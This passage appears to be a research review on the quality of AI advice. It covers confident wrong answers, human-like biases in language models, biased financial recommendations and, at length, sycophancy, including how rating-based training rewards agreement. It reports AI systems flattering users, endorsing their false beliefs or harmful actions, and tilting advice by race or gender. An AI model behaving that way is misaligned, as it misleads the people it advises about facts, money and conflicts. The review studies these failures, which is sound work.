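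People can also be overconfident when the advice is good. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* describes a study in which people with AI did better than people without it but still overestimated their scores, even when paid for accurate estimates.

How often people meet confident errors depends partly on whether a model guesses or declines when it can't answer a question correctly. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a factual test called AA-Omniscience. The test's "hallucination rate" is the percentage of wrong answers among all the questions a model either got wrong or declined to answer. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November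 2026) reports 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

These rates don't measure how often models are wrong in ordinary use. A model that could answer nearly everything people ask could guess whenever it didn't know the answer and still seldom be wrong. The test is also harder than most conversations. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised it in October, it removed questions that had become too easy for the models, so the new rates aren't directly comparable with older ones.

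Guessing can make a model's answers much less reliable, as a rough calculation shows. The highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page in September 2026 was 67%. Suppose two models each answer 67 of 100 such questions correctly, but the first guesses on 59% of the others and the second on only 4%. The first gives about 19 wrong answers and declines 14 questions, so about 77% of the answers it gives are right. The second gives about one wrong answer and declines 32 questions, so 98% of its answers are right.

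Both models are well above the break-even point from Shaw and Nave's first experiment, though that experiment used reasoning puzzles and its figure may not apply to factual questions. But on the 33 questions that neither model can answer, the first model's user gets a wrong answer more often than not, much like the people who asked about the turtle. The second model's user nearly always learns that the model can't answer, and can look elsewhere or leave the question open.

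## Biases in the advice that language models give

A chatbot can get every fact right and still give biased advice. Suppose a saver asks which funds to buy and gets a list of five, all invested in large American companies. The funds exist and the fees are correct, so a fact-check would find no errors. But if the chatbot gives nearly everyone a list like this, it pushes people away from a diversified portfolio. Users will seldom notice, because they would have to compare their answers with many other people's to see the pattern.

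### Where a model's biases come from

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a large amount of text. If people who write about investing mention American technology firms far more often than Brazilian banks, the model becomes more likely to name the American firms when it completes a sentence about what to buy. The same text includes how people talk about losing money, so a model can learn to give more weight to a £100 loss than to a £100 gain.

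Developers then usually train the model on human ratings. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to give each answer a score that predicts which one they will prefer:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

The developers train the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. In the ideal case, this multiplies the odds that the model gives answer A rather than answer B by e^((score of A − score of B)/k), where k is the strength of the penalty.

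Suppose a cautious answer and a bold one are equally sound, but raters prefer the cautious one 60% of the time. The formula gives the cautious answer a lead of about 0.405. If the model originally gave each answer half the time and k is 1, it ends up giving the cautious answer 60% of the time, matching the raters. If k is 0.1, it gives the cautious answer about 98% of the time. A mild preference among raters can therefore lead the model to give the same kind of answer almost every time. If raters like answers that agree with them, the model can also learn to give such answers.

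It is less clear which stage of training causes which bias. Bini and colleagues suspect that human ratings make models' attitudes to risk more human-like, but they didn't test this. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, cites one study that found human-like errors in early GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT, but another that found training a model to follow instructions can introduce new biases.

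In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) came closer to isolating a cause by comparing versions of the same openly available models. Versions trained for mathematical reasoning mostly chose the gamble with the highest average payout. Versions trained for ordinary conversation chose it much less often, and other parts of the training seemed to matter little.

### Giving models the classic experiments

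Researchers usually test a model for bias by giving it questions that psychologists once gave people. Bini and colleagues gave 16 of these questions to 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and asked each model each question 100 times. The questions included the paired gambles with the 1,000 and 2,000 bonuses. Six questions concerned preferences, such as attitudes to risk, and ten concerned beliefs, such as how far to revise a probability after new evidence. The researchers classed every answer as rational, human-like (the mistake most people make) or neither.

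The table shows, for each of the four largest and most advanced models, the number of questions on which more than half of the model's answers were of the given kind.

| Model | Human-like on preferences (out of 6) | Rational on beliefs (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Larger and newer models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences and more rational answers to questions about beliefs. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one preference question, compared with four for Claude 3 Opus. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two belief questions, compared with all ten for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

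A language model could correctly estimate a patient's chance of recovery and still recommend different treatments depending on how she worded the question. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026) gives an investing example. After a negative image cue, GPT estimated an 80% chance that a stock was good, which implies buying it, but its investment advice didn't match that estimate.

Even on beliefs, the large models made some errors. When Bini and colleagues showed them charts of a randomly moving quantity, the models' forecasts were about right one step ahead, but five steps ahead they overestimated how long recent highs and lows would last, which is also a common human error.

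The researchers then tried to correct the biases. Telling the models to think like a rational investor who uses expected utility raised the number of rational answers by 4.3% on questions about preferences and 3.3% on those about beliefs. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility didn't help. Adding a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with an instruction to avoid the mistakes it described, cut the number of rational answers by about 29% on the three questions tested.

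The models date from 2023 and 2024, so these scores are weak evidence of how today's chatbots behave. Asking one model a question a hundred times is also more like asking one person with no memory a hundred times than like asking a hundred people. The best-known questions appear all over the internet, along with the correct answers and the usual mistakes, so a model may be repeating published material.

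### Whether longer reasoning helps

Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Psychologists often blame biases on quick, intuitive thinking that slower thought can correct. If models worked the same way, more reasoning should make them less biased.

Kraishan tested this with seven models and 12,350 calls. The test used 30 management decisions, five for each of six biases. Each decision came in a plain version and in one with an irrelevant feature, such as an arbitrary number that might act as an anchor. The models answered on a scale of numbered options, and Kraishan scored the difference:

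bias score = d × (average answer with the feature − average answer without it) / (number of options − 1)

Here d is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the model's answer moved in the direction people's answers usually do. On a scale with 11 options, a score of 0.1 is a shift of one option.

| Bias | What people tend to do | Models' average score |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Drift towards a number they have just seen | 0.163 |
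| Framing | Choose differently after gain and loss wording | −0.336 |
| Loss aversion | Mind losses more than equal gains | −0.586 |
| Confirmation bias | Favour evidence for what they already believe | −0.139 |
| Escalation of commitment | Keep funding a failing project they have already paid for | −0.070 |
| Availability | Judge by examples that come easily to mind | −0.035 |

Only the results for anchoring and framing were statistically reliable. The score for loss aversion was the largest, but it varied so much across the five decisions that it could be due to chance. All seven models showed anchoring in the same direction as humans and framing effects in the opposite direction. A reversed bias is still a fault in an adviser, because the wording of a question shouldn't shift the answer in either direction.

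More reasoning didn't reliably reduce these biases. The reasoning models' scores were 0.031 further from zero than those of comparable models without reasoning, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test also covered only fairly short reasoning. Kraishan allowed up to 8,192 tokens (a token is roughly a short word or part of one), but Claude Haiku 4.5 never averaged more than 620, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 whatever the limit. Telling models to restate the numbers in the question before answering lowered anchoring on all five anchoring decisions, but the average reduction was only 0.015 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

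Ge and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They gave gambles to 20 models and 360 people. Gain or loss wording and the order of the options hardly affected the reasoning models. Both affected the conversational models, which were more sensitive to gain and loss wording than the people were.

The disagreement most likely comes from the kind of question asked. A model can calculate the average payout of a gamble, but the management decisions in Kraishan's study had no equivalent figure to calculate. Most requests for advice are more like the management decisions.

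A model that calculates average payouts correctly can still give bad advice. Ge and colleagues compared models with an investor who always takes the highest average payout, and the reasoning models came close to matching that investor. But a model that always recommended an 85% chance of $1,000 over a sure $800 would be a poor adviser for someone who needs the $800 for rent.

### Is "human-like bias" the right description?

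In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) compared six models with 198 students. They used situations like the disease problem, in which a sure option saves a third of what is at risk and a gamble saves everything or nothing. The models answered without a reasoning step.

All six models chose the sure option less often when the options were worded as losses. The drop ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick, compared with 19 among students who had read little or nothing extra about the options. So these models, unlike Kraishan's, erred in the same direction as people, and apparently by more. Chandramouli and Gernand decline to compare the sizes directly, because the students always saw the gain-worded situations first and never saw the same situation in both wordings. But Ge and colleagues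 gave people and models the same gambles, and also found conversational models more sensitive to framing than people.

The models' framing effects also changed easily. Paraphrases that kept all the numbers and the gain or loss wording changed the gap by up to 50 points, depending on the model. In other runs, models could read some of seven cards that gave more details about the options. GPT-4o-mini's gap was 60 points with no cards, 36 with two and 66 with four. The gap shrank in most of the other models, but most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble, so the cards may simply have pushed the models towards the sure option.

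A model can also reach a human-looking answer by copying. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. The models were told that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas and so on. These choices don't show that people like Tenits more, because the Tenits option was always worth more. Both models still favoured Tenits afterwards, about as strongly as when people had shown a real preference by giving up money to get one of the currencies. In that version, 37.5% of runs followed the popular currency when doing so cost nothing, and 17% did when it halved the average payout.

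When the models read about people who turned down fair bets, they turned down more bets themselves. Whether the report covered 43 people or 10,583 made no detectable difference.

The models even copied behaviour that the text they read called a bias. Without an abstract to read, GPT-4o weighed losses about 1.09 times as heavily as gains. After reading the abstract of Brown and colleagues' meta-analysis, which put the human figure at nearly 2, it weighed them 1.79 times as heavily. After an abstract that reported almost no loss aversion, it weighed them 1.04 times as heavily. Qwen's figures differed in the same direction but by much less, at 1.17 after the first abstract and 1.05 after the second.

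This last experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, which could reasonably mean answering as the paper's participants would. The currency experiment had no such instruction and is better evidence of copying. Copying may also explain why the summary of Kahneman and Tversky's work backfired for Bini and colleagues. A list of human mistakes gives a model examples to imitate, and telling it to avoid them may not be enough. Still, all these experiments put the human behaviour in the prompt, so they are only indirect evidence about what models absorb in training.

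"Human-like" therefore describes the direction of some errors fairly well, but not their size or cause. Across all of Ge and colleagues' gambles, the correlation between people's choices and those of any leading model was at most 0.42. Someone who audits an adviser by looking only for familiar human mistakes could miss a reversed framing effect. A safer test is to change a detail that shouldn't matter and measure how far the advice moves in either direction.

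### Wording and high-stakes advice

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, ran that kind of test on questions closer to the ones people ask. They wrote 240 situations about health, money, careers and legal rights, each involving a decision about whether to take an action. One version of a situation might describe a treatment as having an 80% chance of success, and another as having a 20% chance of not succeeding. Seven models had to answer yes, no or uncertain.

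The wording changed the answer in 32.4% of cases. Direct switches between yes and no were rare, at 0.63%. In about 92% of the changes, wording in terms of losses moved the answer from yes to uncertain or from uncertain to no. GPT-4o-mini changed its answer in 63% of cases, and the other six models in 22% to 33%.

Loss wording made these models more cautious, whereas in the disease problem it makes people more likely to gamble. The two results are compatible because the wording affects different options. In the disease problem, it makes both options sound like losses, and the gamble offers a chance of escaping them. In Zhang and colleagues' questions, loss wording makes only the proposed action sound bad, and the user can choose not to take it.

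A change from "yes" to "uncertain" could determine whether a patient books an operation or puts it off. This bias is fairly easy to reduce. In a test of three models, putting the probability into a standard form before the model answered reduced the share of changed answers from 34% to 7%.

### What models tell people to buy

Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025) found in *Biased echoes*, across four studies of investment advice, that language models increased the risks of private investors' portfolios in five ways. The portfolios were too concentrated in one region and in a few industries, put too much money into recent winners, relied too heavily on active investment choices and had excessive fees. Several attempts to correct the models only partly worked. Individual investors make many of the same mistakes, so the models may have learned them from what investors write.

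Models also systematically favour specific products, according to *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025), which used 567,000 samples covering shares, funds, cryptocurrencies, savings and whole portfolios. A human adviser who favours one fund affects a few hundred clients. A popular chatbot with the same bias could lead all its users to buy that fund and push up its price, and the paper warns of financial bubbles.

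### The same household, a different client

Financial advice to households with identical finances should rarely differ because of race or gender. Swarn Chatterjee, Brenda Cude and Gianni Nicolini asked seven chatbots about emergency savings, retirement withdrawals and investments, then repeated the questions, changing only the race and gender of the head of the household (reported in Quartz, 2026).

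Recommended emergency savings ranged from $19,500 to $37,500 depending on the chatbot. According to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (Sun Media, 2026), ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek tended to tell women and African Americans to keep larger emergency funds, and Meta AI more often recommended conservative investments to women. Claude recommended $37,500 in every case, which was higher than most of the others.

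The University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* notes that the advice wasn't necessarily incorrect. Common rules of thumb for emergency savings range from three to six months' spending, so one sensible figure can be double another. A chatbot might also be drawing on real averages, such as women living longer than men, which matters for a pension. But an average is a weak reason to treat a particular woman differently when the chatbot has been given her income, savings and debts. A woman who keeps more in cash and less in shares because of such advice will probably have less money when she retires.

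### Advice that improves on what people do

The most favourable evidence comes from a study that used questions written by ordinary people. For *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances to an AI and ask for advice on spending and investing. The researchers then simulated whole lives. At each age, they took a question from a respondent similar to the simulated person, updated the income and other details, and sent the question to GPT-5.2. Another model turned the reply into amounts to save and invest, which the simulated person followed before moving to the next age.

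They compared the results with life-cycle theory, the standard economic account of how to spread spending over a lifetime. Under this theory, people should build up emergency savings, invest in a broad range of shares, and hold fewer shares later in life, when they have fewer working years left to make up a loss.

GPT-5.2's advice would move most people in that direction. A third of the respondents owned no shares, while nearly everyone who followed the advice for life would own some, mostly through diversified funds. More than a fifth of respondents in every age group had under $10,000 in financial wealth, but almost all the simulated people had more than that by age 30. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra produced similar results.

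This can be reconciled with Winder and colleagues' results. They looked at the risks in the portfolios that models recommend, while Choukhmane and colleagues compared the advice with what people already do. A portfolio with too many American technology shares can still be an improvement for someone who keeps all her savings in cash. The models in the newer study may also be better.

GPT-5.2 had biases of its own. One was an extreme preference for saving. Economists describe patience with a discount factor, β:

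lifetime utility = u(this year) + β × u(next year) + β² × u(the year after) + …

Most people care somewhat more about the present than the future, which makes β, the annual discount factor, less than 1. The value that best fits GPT-5.2's advice is 1.034, which means a pleasure 30 years away counts 1.034³⁰, or about 2.7, times as much as the same pleasure today. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest a charitable explanation, that an adviser might aim high on purpose because people tend to save less than they are told to.

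The advice also relied on rules of thumb. Thirty-one per cent of the recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%. In retirement, more than 98% of recommended withdrawals were at or below 4% of savings, in line with a rule popular among financial planners. Withdrawals under the life-cycle model were almost always larger. People who follow the rule too strictly may live more frugally than they need to and die with money they would have liked to spend.

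After a job loss, income in the simulation fell by about half, and GPT-5.2 recommended cutting spending by a similar proportion, even when the person had enough savings to avoid the cut. It also seldom recommended rebalancing, which a robo-adviser does automatically. When the researchers wrote a more detailed question, the advice led to steadier spending and used fewer round numbers, but it still didn't include rebalancing.

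The questions people asked also affected the advice. Simulated people who followed the replies to men's questions had about 5% more wealth at 60 than those who followed the replies to women's, partly because GPT-5.2 recommended more shares to men. To find out why, the researchers took questions that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added a line such as "I am a man". About two-thirds of the gap in diversified shares remained when men's and women's questions carried the same label, so that part came from what they had written and the other third from the label. Labels for race made essentially no difference, unlike in the study of seven chatbots, though the two studies asked different questions and measured different recommendations.

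The simulation assumes that people do exactly what GPT-5.2 recommends at every age. It estimates what the advice is worth to someone who follows it, but not how many people would follow it.

### Whether people absorb an AI's bias

People might also adopt an adviser's bias and then apply it when the adviser isn't there. Glickman and Sharot (2025) tested this in a series of experiments with 1,401 people, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*.

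In one experiment, people glimpsed 12 faces at a time and judged whether the group looked more happy or more sad on average. The sets were balanced, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained a neural network on these answers, and it amplified this slight bias, choosing "more sad" 65% of the time. Training on ratings can have a similar effect.

New participants then judged the faces, saw the network's answer and could change their own. They changed it in about 33% of disagreements with the network, but in only about 11% of disagreements when they saw another person's answers instead. The network also affected the judgements people made before seeing its answer. These were "more sad" about 50% of the time at the start and about 56% by the end. People who saw only other people's answers did not become detectably more biased.

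A second experiment used images of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion. The images greatly overrepresented white men relative to their share of the profession. Participants looked at photographs of six people and picked the one they thought most likely to be a financial manager. They chose a white man 32% of the time before seeing the generated images and 38% afterwards.

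These shifts were small and came from quick judgements repeated many times. Nobody in these experiments asked a chatbot for advice, so the results are only suggestive about someone who asks one question about her pension. They are more relevant to a person who consults the same chatbot every day. Participants were often unaware of how much the AI had influenced them, which would make it hard to correct for its bias.

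The same process can also improve people's judgement. In Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate themselves. Daily use of a chatbot that handles probability correctly could likewise teach people to judge risks better, provided that its advice follows from its estimates.

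## Advice that agrees with the user

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user beyond what the facts support. It pushes each user towards what she already thinks, whereas a model that favours American technology shares pushes most savers in the same direction. If one saver says she is about to sell all her shares and another says he is about to buy more, a sycophantic chatbot may tell both that their plans are sound.

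### What counts as sycophancy

A chatbot may agree with a user simply because she is right. One way to find out is to see whether its answer changes when her opinion does. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* applies this test to factual questions. The researchers put each question to a model plainly, then again with a wrong belief added, such as "I think the answer is X". Questions that the model gets wrong both times cancel out:

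sycophancy = error rate when the user states a wrong belief − error rate when she states none

Tact affects only how an adviser words its advice. A doctor who gently tells a patient that his drinking is damaging his liver is tactful, while one who tells him not to worry is sycophantic. Personalisation changes the advice itself for a good reason, such as the user's age, savings or goals, but a user's confidence that a share will rise is not a good reason. Values are harder to classify. If a parent says that evenings at home matter more to her than a promotion, an adviser can reasonably accept that, but it doesn't have the same reason to accept her belief that her employer will offer the promotion again next year.

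A chatbot can also flatter a user while disagreeing with her. If she says she thinks she did something wrong, it might answer that she did what was right for her. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, call this social sycophancy, in which the model affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. Social sycophancy is harder to measure than factual agreement because there is often no correct answer to compare the chatbot's response with.

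### How training on approval can reward agreement

Training on human ratings can make a model sycophantic if raters prefer answers that agree with the user. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, suggest two reasons why raters might. A supportive answer can seem kinder, even to a rater who thinks the user is wrong, and some raters share the user's mistake. The second reason should matter most when users rate the answers to their own questions, as they do when they click a thumbs-up button.

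The researchers took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available models of the kind developers use in training. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the researchers had a language model generate several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, the model became more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others. Training on ratings therefore doesn't always reward agreement, but overall, the version of the model with this training agreed with users' errors more often than the version without it.

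The effect also depends on how the model behaved before training on ratings. In the earlier example, the model initially gave the raters' preferred answer half the time. If a model instead agreed with a false belief only 1% of the time, the same 60% preference among raters would raise that rate to 1.5% with a strong penalty for drifting from the original model (k = 1), but to 37% with a weak one (k = 0.1). A model that almost always gave the right answer can therefore still learn to agree with the wrong one.

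OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that some versions of GPT-4o were "overly flattering or agreeable", according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*.

### When the user chooses the question

Confirmation bias affects what people ask as well as what they believe. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites research in which people searched for phrases like "caffeine health risks" when "caffeine health effects" would have given them a more balanced picture. They didn't recognise that their searches were slanted.

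A question to a chatbot can be slanted in the same way. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) contrasts asking what happens if you eat watermelon seeds with asking why it is harmful to eat them. The second question assumes a danger that doesn't exist. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested AI systems that look up sources before answering, by adding a hypothesis to the requests. Wrong hypotheses reduced accuracy by up to 43.5 percentage points, depending on the system, while correct ones from the user generally improved it.

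Batista and Griffiths argue that an agreeable chatbot can mislead even a user who has no confirmation bias. They tested this with a version of psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to find the hidden rule that all three numbers must be even. A typical wrong guess is "numbers that go up by two".

Suppose someone thinks those two rules are equally likely, and that only one sequence in ten would go up by two if the rule were just "even numbers". The chatbot shows her 8-10-12. By Bayes' rule, she should now be 91% sure that the numbers have to go up by two, and after another such sequence, 99% sure. Her reasoning is correct if the chatbot picks sequences at random. If it picks them to fit her guess, she has learned nothing, and she is more confident only because she doesn't know how it chose them.

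In the experiment, 557 people told a chatbot their guess, saw a new sequence and guessed again, for three rounds in all.

| How the chatbot behaved | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Showed random even numbers | 29.5% |
| Showed sequences that contradicted the guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| Showed sequences that fitted the guess | 8.4% |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1 | 5.9% |

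The ordinary model did about as badly as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses, and raised their confidence by a similar amount. The comparison with random sequences is the most convincing. The difference between confirming and contradicting sequences could be due to chance.

People can also use a chatbot to confirm beliefs about investments. *The Double-Edged Mind*, a working paper from the Frankfurt research institute SAFE, describes an experiment in which 374 people made investment decisions with money at stake. Some had a chatbot, some had a search engine and the rest had no extra source of information. People with the chatbot were more likely than the others to enter the stock market and stay invested. They also found investing less difficult and were more confident in their choices.

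The researchers had also planted certain beliefs in participants, and the chatbot let them confirm and strengthen those beliefs. According to the paper, this can happen even with an unbiased chatbot, because users can prompt it to support whatever they want to believe, for example by asking only for reasons to buy a share.

Getting more people to invest may be a benefit, but whether it helps a particular saver depends on what she buys and why. A saver who has used a chatbot to convince herself of a false belief about a share may invest too much in it, and with more confidence than if she had used a search engine.

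### Quarrels and apologies

Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister also chooses which facts to give it. Cheng and colleagues tested how 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, respond to questions of this kind. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

The figure appears to be in percentage points. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people affirmed 39% of the actions, and the models' average was 48 points higher. The models also affirmed 51% of the actions in 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models affirmed 47%.

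These rates leave out replies that neither clearly affirmed nor clearly rejected the action. When the models took a clear side, they were very likely to agree with the user, but on the general requests the median model took a clear side in only 885 of its 3,027 replies.

In three experiments with 2,405 people, Cheng and colleagues then tested how such replies affect users. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives in a live chat with a model that either endorsed or criticised their actions. The table gives the effect of sycophantic replies compared with critical ones, on a scale from 1 to 7, with 95% confidence intervals.

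| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone (804 people) | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled AI or human (801) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| Own conflict, live chat (800) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

The effects were smallest for people's own conflicts, where participants' belief that they were right rose by about 25% and their willingness to repair the relationship fell by about 10%. In their messages to the other person, half of the participants who had read sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read critical ones.

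Participants nevertheless thought better of the sycophantic replies. In the live chat, they trusted the sycophantic model more, by a little under half a point, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. A warm tone did not change the effect on people's judgements, which suggests that the endorsement caused the harm, not the friendliness. People trusted replies more when they were labelled as human rather than AI, but the human label did not make the replies influence their judgements more.

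The experiments had no group without advice. The researchers considered using neutral replies, but found people often read them as approval. So the results could mean that the sycophantic model made people more stubborn, that the critical one made them more apologetic, or both. Some participants in the live chat may also have had nothing to apologise for.

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the comparison with humans in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science* in July 2026. As Simanaitis (2026) reports in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Meng argued that highly rated online comments and expert replies may not reflect how people talk to each other, and that people are probably sycophantic too. Meng added that a less sycophantic AI might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

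In their reply, also titled *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues agree that no single human baseline is perfect. They chose people with no stake in the conflict because users often see AI as a neutral outsider, and they got similar results with a separate group of online workers. It is still unclear whether a user's friends would agree with her as often as a chatbot does. If they also flatter her, she has more need of an adviser who doesn't. Meng's objection weakens the 49% figure more than it weakens the three experiments, which compared one kind of reply with another.

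### Sycophantic advice that narrowed the gap

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compared sycophantic advice with no advice. Their 1,500 American participants each made 10 decisions from a set of 30. These included dividing $1,000 between savings and a stock fund, giving part of $3 to a stranger, estimating a tax bill and rating a policy that would raise both incomes and prices. Most decisions could affect participants' pay.

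Participants said which way they were leaning, such as towards giving the stranger a lot or a little. They then decided either alone or after discussing the choice for about three minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. In half of the chats, the model had a hidden instruction to help the participant feel confident about their leaning.

If sycophancy drives people to extremes, talking to a chatbot should widen the gap between people who lean in opposite directions. The researchers measured this gap in standard deviations of the choices people made without a chatbot.

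| | No chat | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the chatbot's arguments that favoured the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between the two groups' choices | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, yet it narrowed the gap by about a fifth. Each group moved towards the other by a similar amount. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 kinds of decision, though the change was at least marginally significant in only 10. The only widening that was at least marginally significant was in how much to pay for coffee. The results were similar for moral and non-moral decisions, and for questions with and without a right answer. The more sycophantic chatbot barely narrowed the gap, but it did not widen it compared with no advice.

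Of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap, and only 10% predicted a narrowing as large as the one observed. The researchers answered questions about sycophancy first, which Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge may have influenced their predictions.

A narrower gap isn't always an improvement, because two savers who feel differently about risk should hold different portfolios, and advice that moves both to the middle may suit neither. But on questions with a right answer, people's errors were also 0.12 standard deviations smaller after the ordinary chat. On the other questions, the main sign of benefit is that people felt more confident. This is weak evidence because bad advice can also raise confidence.

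### How tilted advice can bring two users closer

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that the chatbot's advice contains useful information as well as flattery. Suppose Ana is leaning towards putting £800 of her £1,000 in shares, while Ben is leaning towards £200. Without flattery, the chatbot would recommend £500 to both, but it shifts its advice £100 towards what each user already favours, so it suggests £600 to Ana and £400 to Ben.

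If Ana and Ben both give the chatbot's advice a weight of 0.4 and take it at face value, Ana moves from £800 to £720 and Ben from £200 to £280. The gap between them shrinks from £600 to £440, even though the chatbot shifted its advice towards each person's own figure.

If they know that chatbots usually tilt their advice by £100, they can correct for it. Ana treats £600 as £500 and moves to £680, while Ben treats £400 as £500 and moves to £320. The gap is now £360, exactly what it would have been if the chatbot had been honest and they had trusted it. In general:

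change in gap = weight × (2 × (actual tilt − expected tilt) − original gap)

| Actual tilt | Gap if they expect no tilt | Gap if they expect £100 |
|---|---|---|
| £100 | £440 | £360 |
| £200 | £520 | £440 |
| £300 | £600 | £520 |
| £400 | £680 | £600 |

Ana discounts sycophancy on average but not at the margin. She subtracts the £100 of flattery she is used to. If the chatbot tilts its advice by another £100, she can't tell the extra flattery from real information, so she ends up £40 closer to her original view than she otherwise would. The more sycophantic chatbot in the experiment may have had this effect.

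However, the table also shows that the gap can narrow even if people don't discount the advice at all. If Ana and Ben are completely naive, they still end up closer together unless the tilt reaches £300. The narrowing in the experiment therefore doesn't prove that people see through flattery. Better evidence is that the gap narrowed more among people who use AI at least weekly. They have had more chance to learn what chatbots are like, though they may differ from other people in other ways.

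The evidence that information narrowed the gap is stronger, though still correlational. The gap narrowed more when the chatbot mentioned more facts or a larger share of opposing arguments, and, on questions with a right answer, when it gave a number close to that answer. The gap did not narrow more in longer chats, so extra time to think is a less likely explanation.

### Whether companies will make chatbots more sycophantic

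Cheng and colleagues worry that companies have little reason to reduce sycophancy because users like it. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for signs that sycophancy will get worse by sending the experiment's opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but about three-quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment. Conlon and Schwardmann found no upward trend since 2024. The comparison covered only first replies, so it would not detect models that start agreeing with the user only after a long argument.

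Participants didn't prefer the more sycophantic chatbot either. On a five-point scale, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, although that difference was only marginally significant. The gap narrowed at least as much on decisions where people wanted a chat as on those where they didn't, so they weren't asking for chats mainly where a chat would do harm.

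This is consistent with Cheng and colleagues' finding that people preferred the sycophantic model. Their participants rated either a model that took their side or one that criticised them, while Conlon and Schwardmann's compared a fairly agreeable model with a very agreeable one. People may like some agreement but not more than they already get. In that case, companies have little reason to make their models more or less sycophantic.

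### What could reconcile the studies

In all the studies, more sycophantic advice left people closer to their original view than less sycophantic advice did. But the studies compared sycophantic advice with different alternatives, so Cheng and colleagues' results don't show whether people would have been better off without the chatbot, and Conlon and Schwardmann's don't show how much a critical adviser would have helped.

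The amount of new information in the advice also differed. In the number puzzle, sequences chosen to fit a guess gave participants no new information. In Conlon and Schwardmann's decisions, the chatbot had the rules of the task, and 38% of its arguments went against the user's leaning. In a quarrel, nearly all the chatbot's information comes from one side, so a user who discounts the flattery still can't recover the other person's perspective. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to consider that perspective.

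The outcomes also differed. Cheng and colleagues measured how right people felt and what they intended to do, while Conlon and Schwardmann mostly measured choices with money at stake. Deciding how much of $3 to give a stranger is a moral choice, but it doesn't require anyone to admit to having hurt someone. Political opinions may be closer to quarrels than such choices are. Conlon and Schwardmann note that in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Rathje and colleagues, standard models had no effect on political attitudes, but explicitly sycophantic ones sometimes did.

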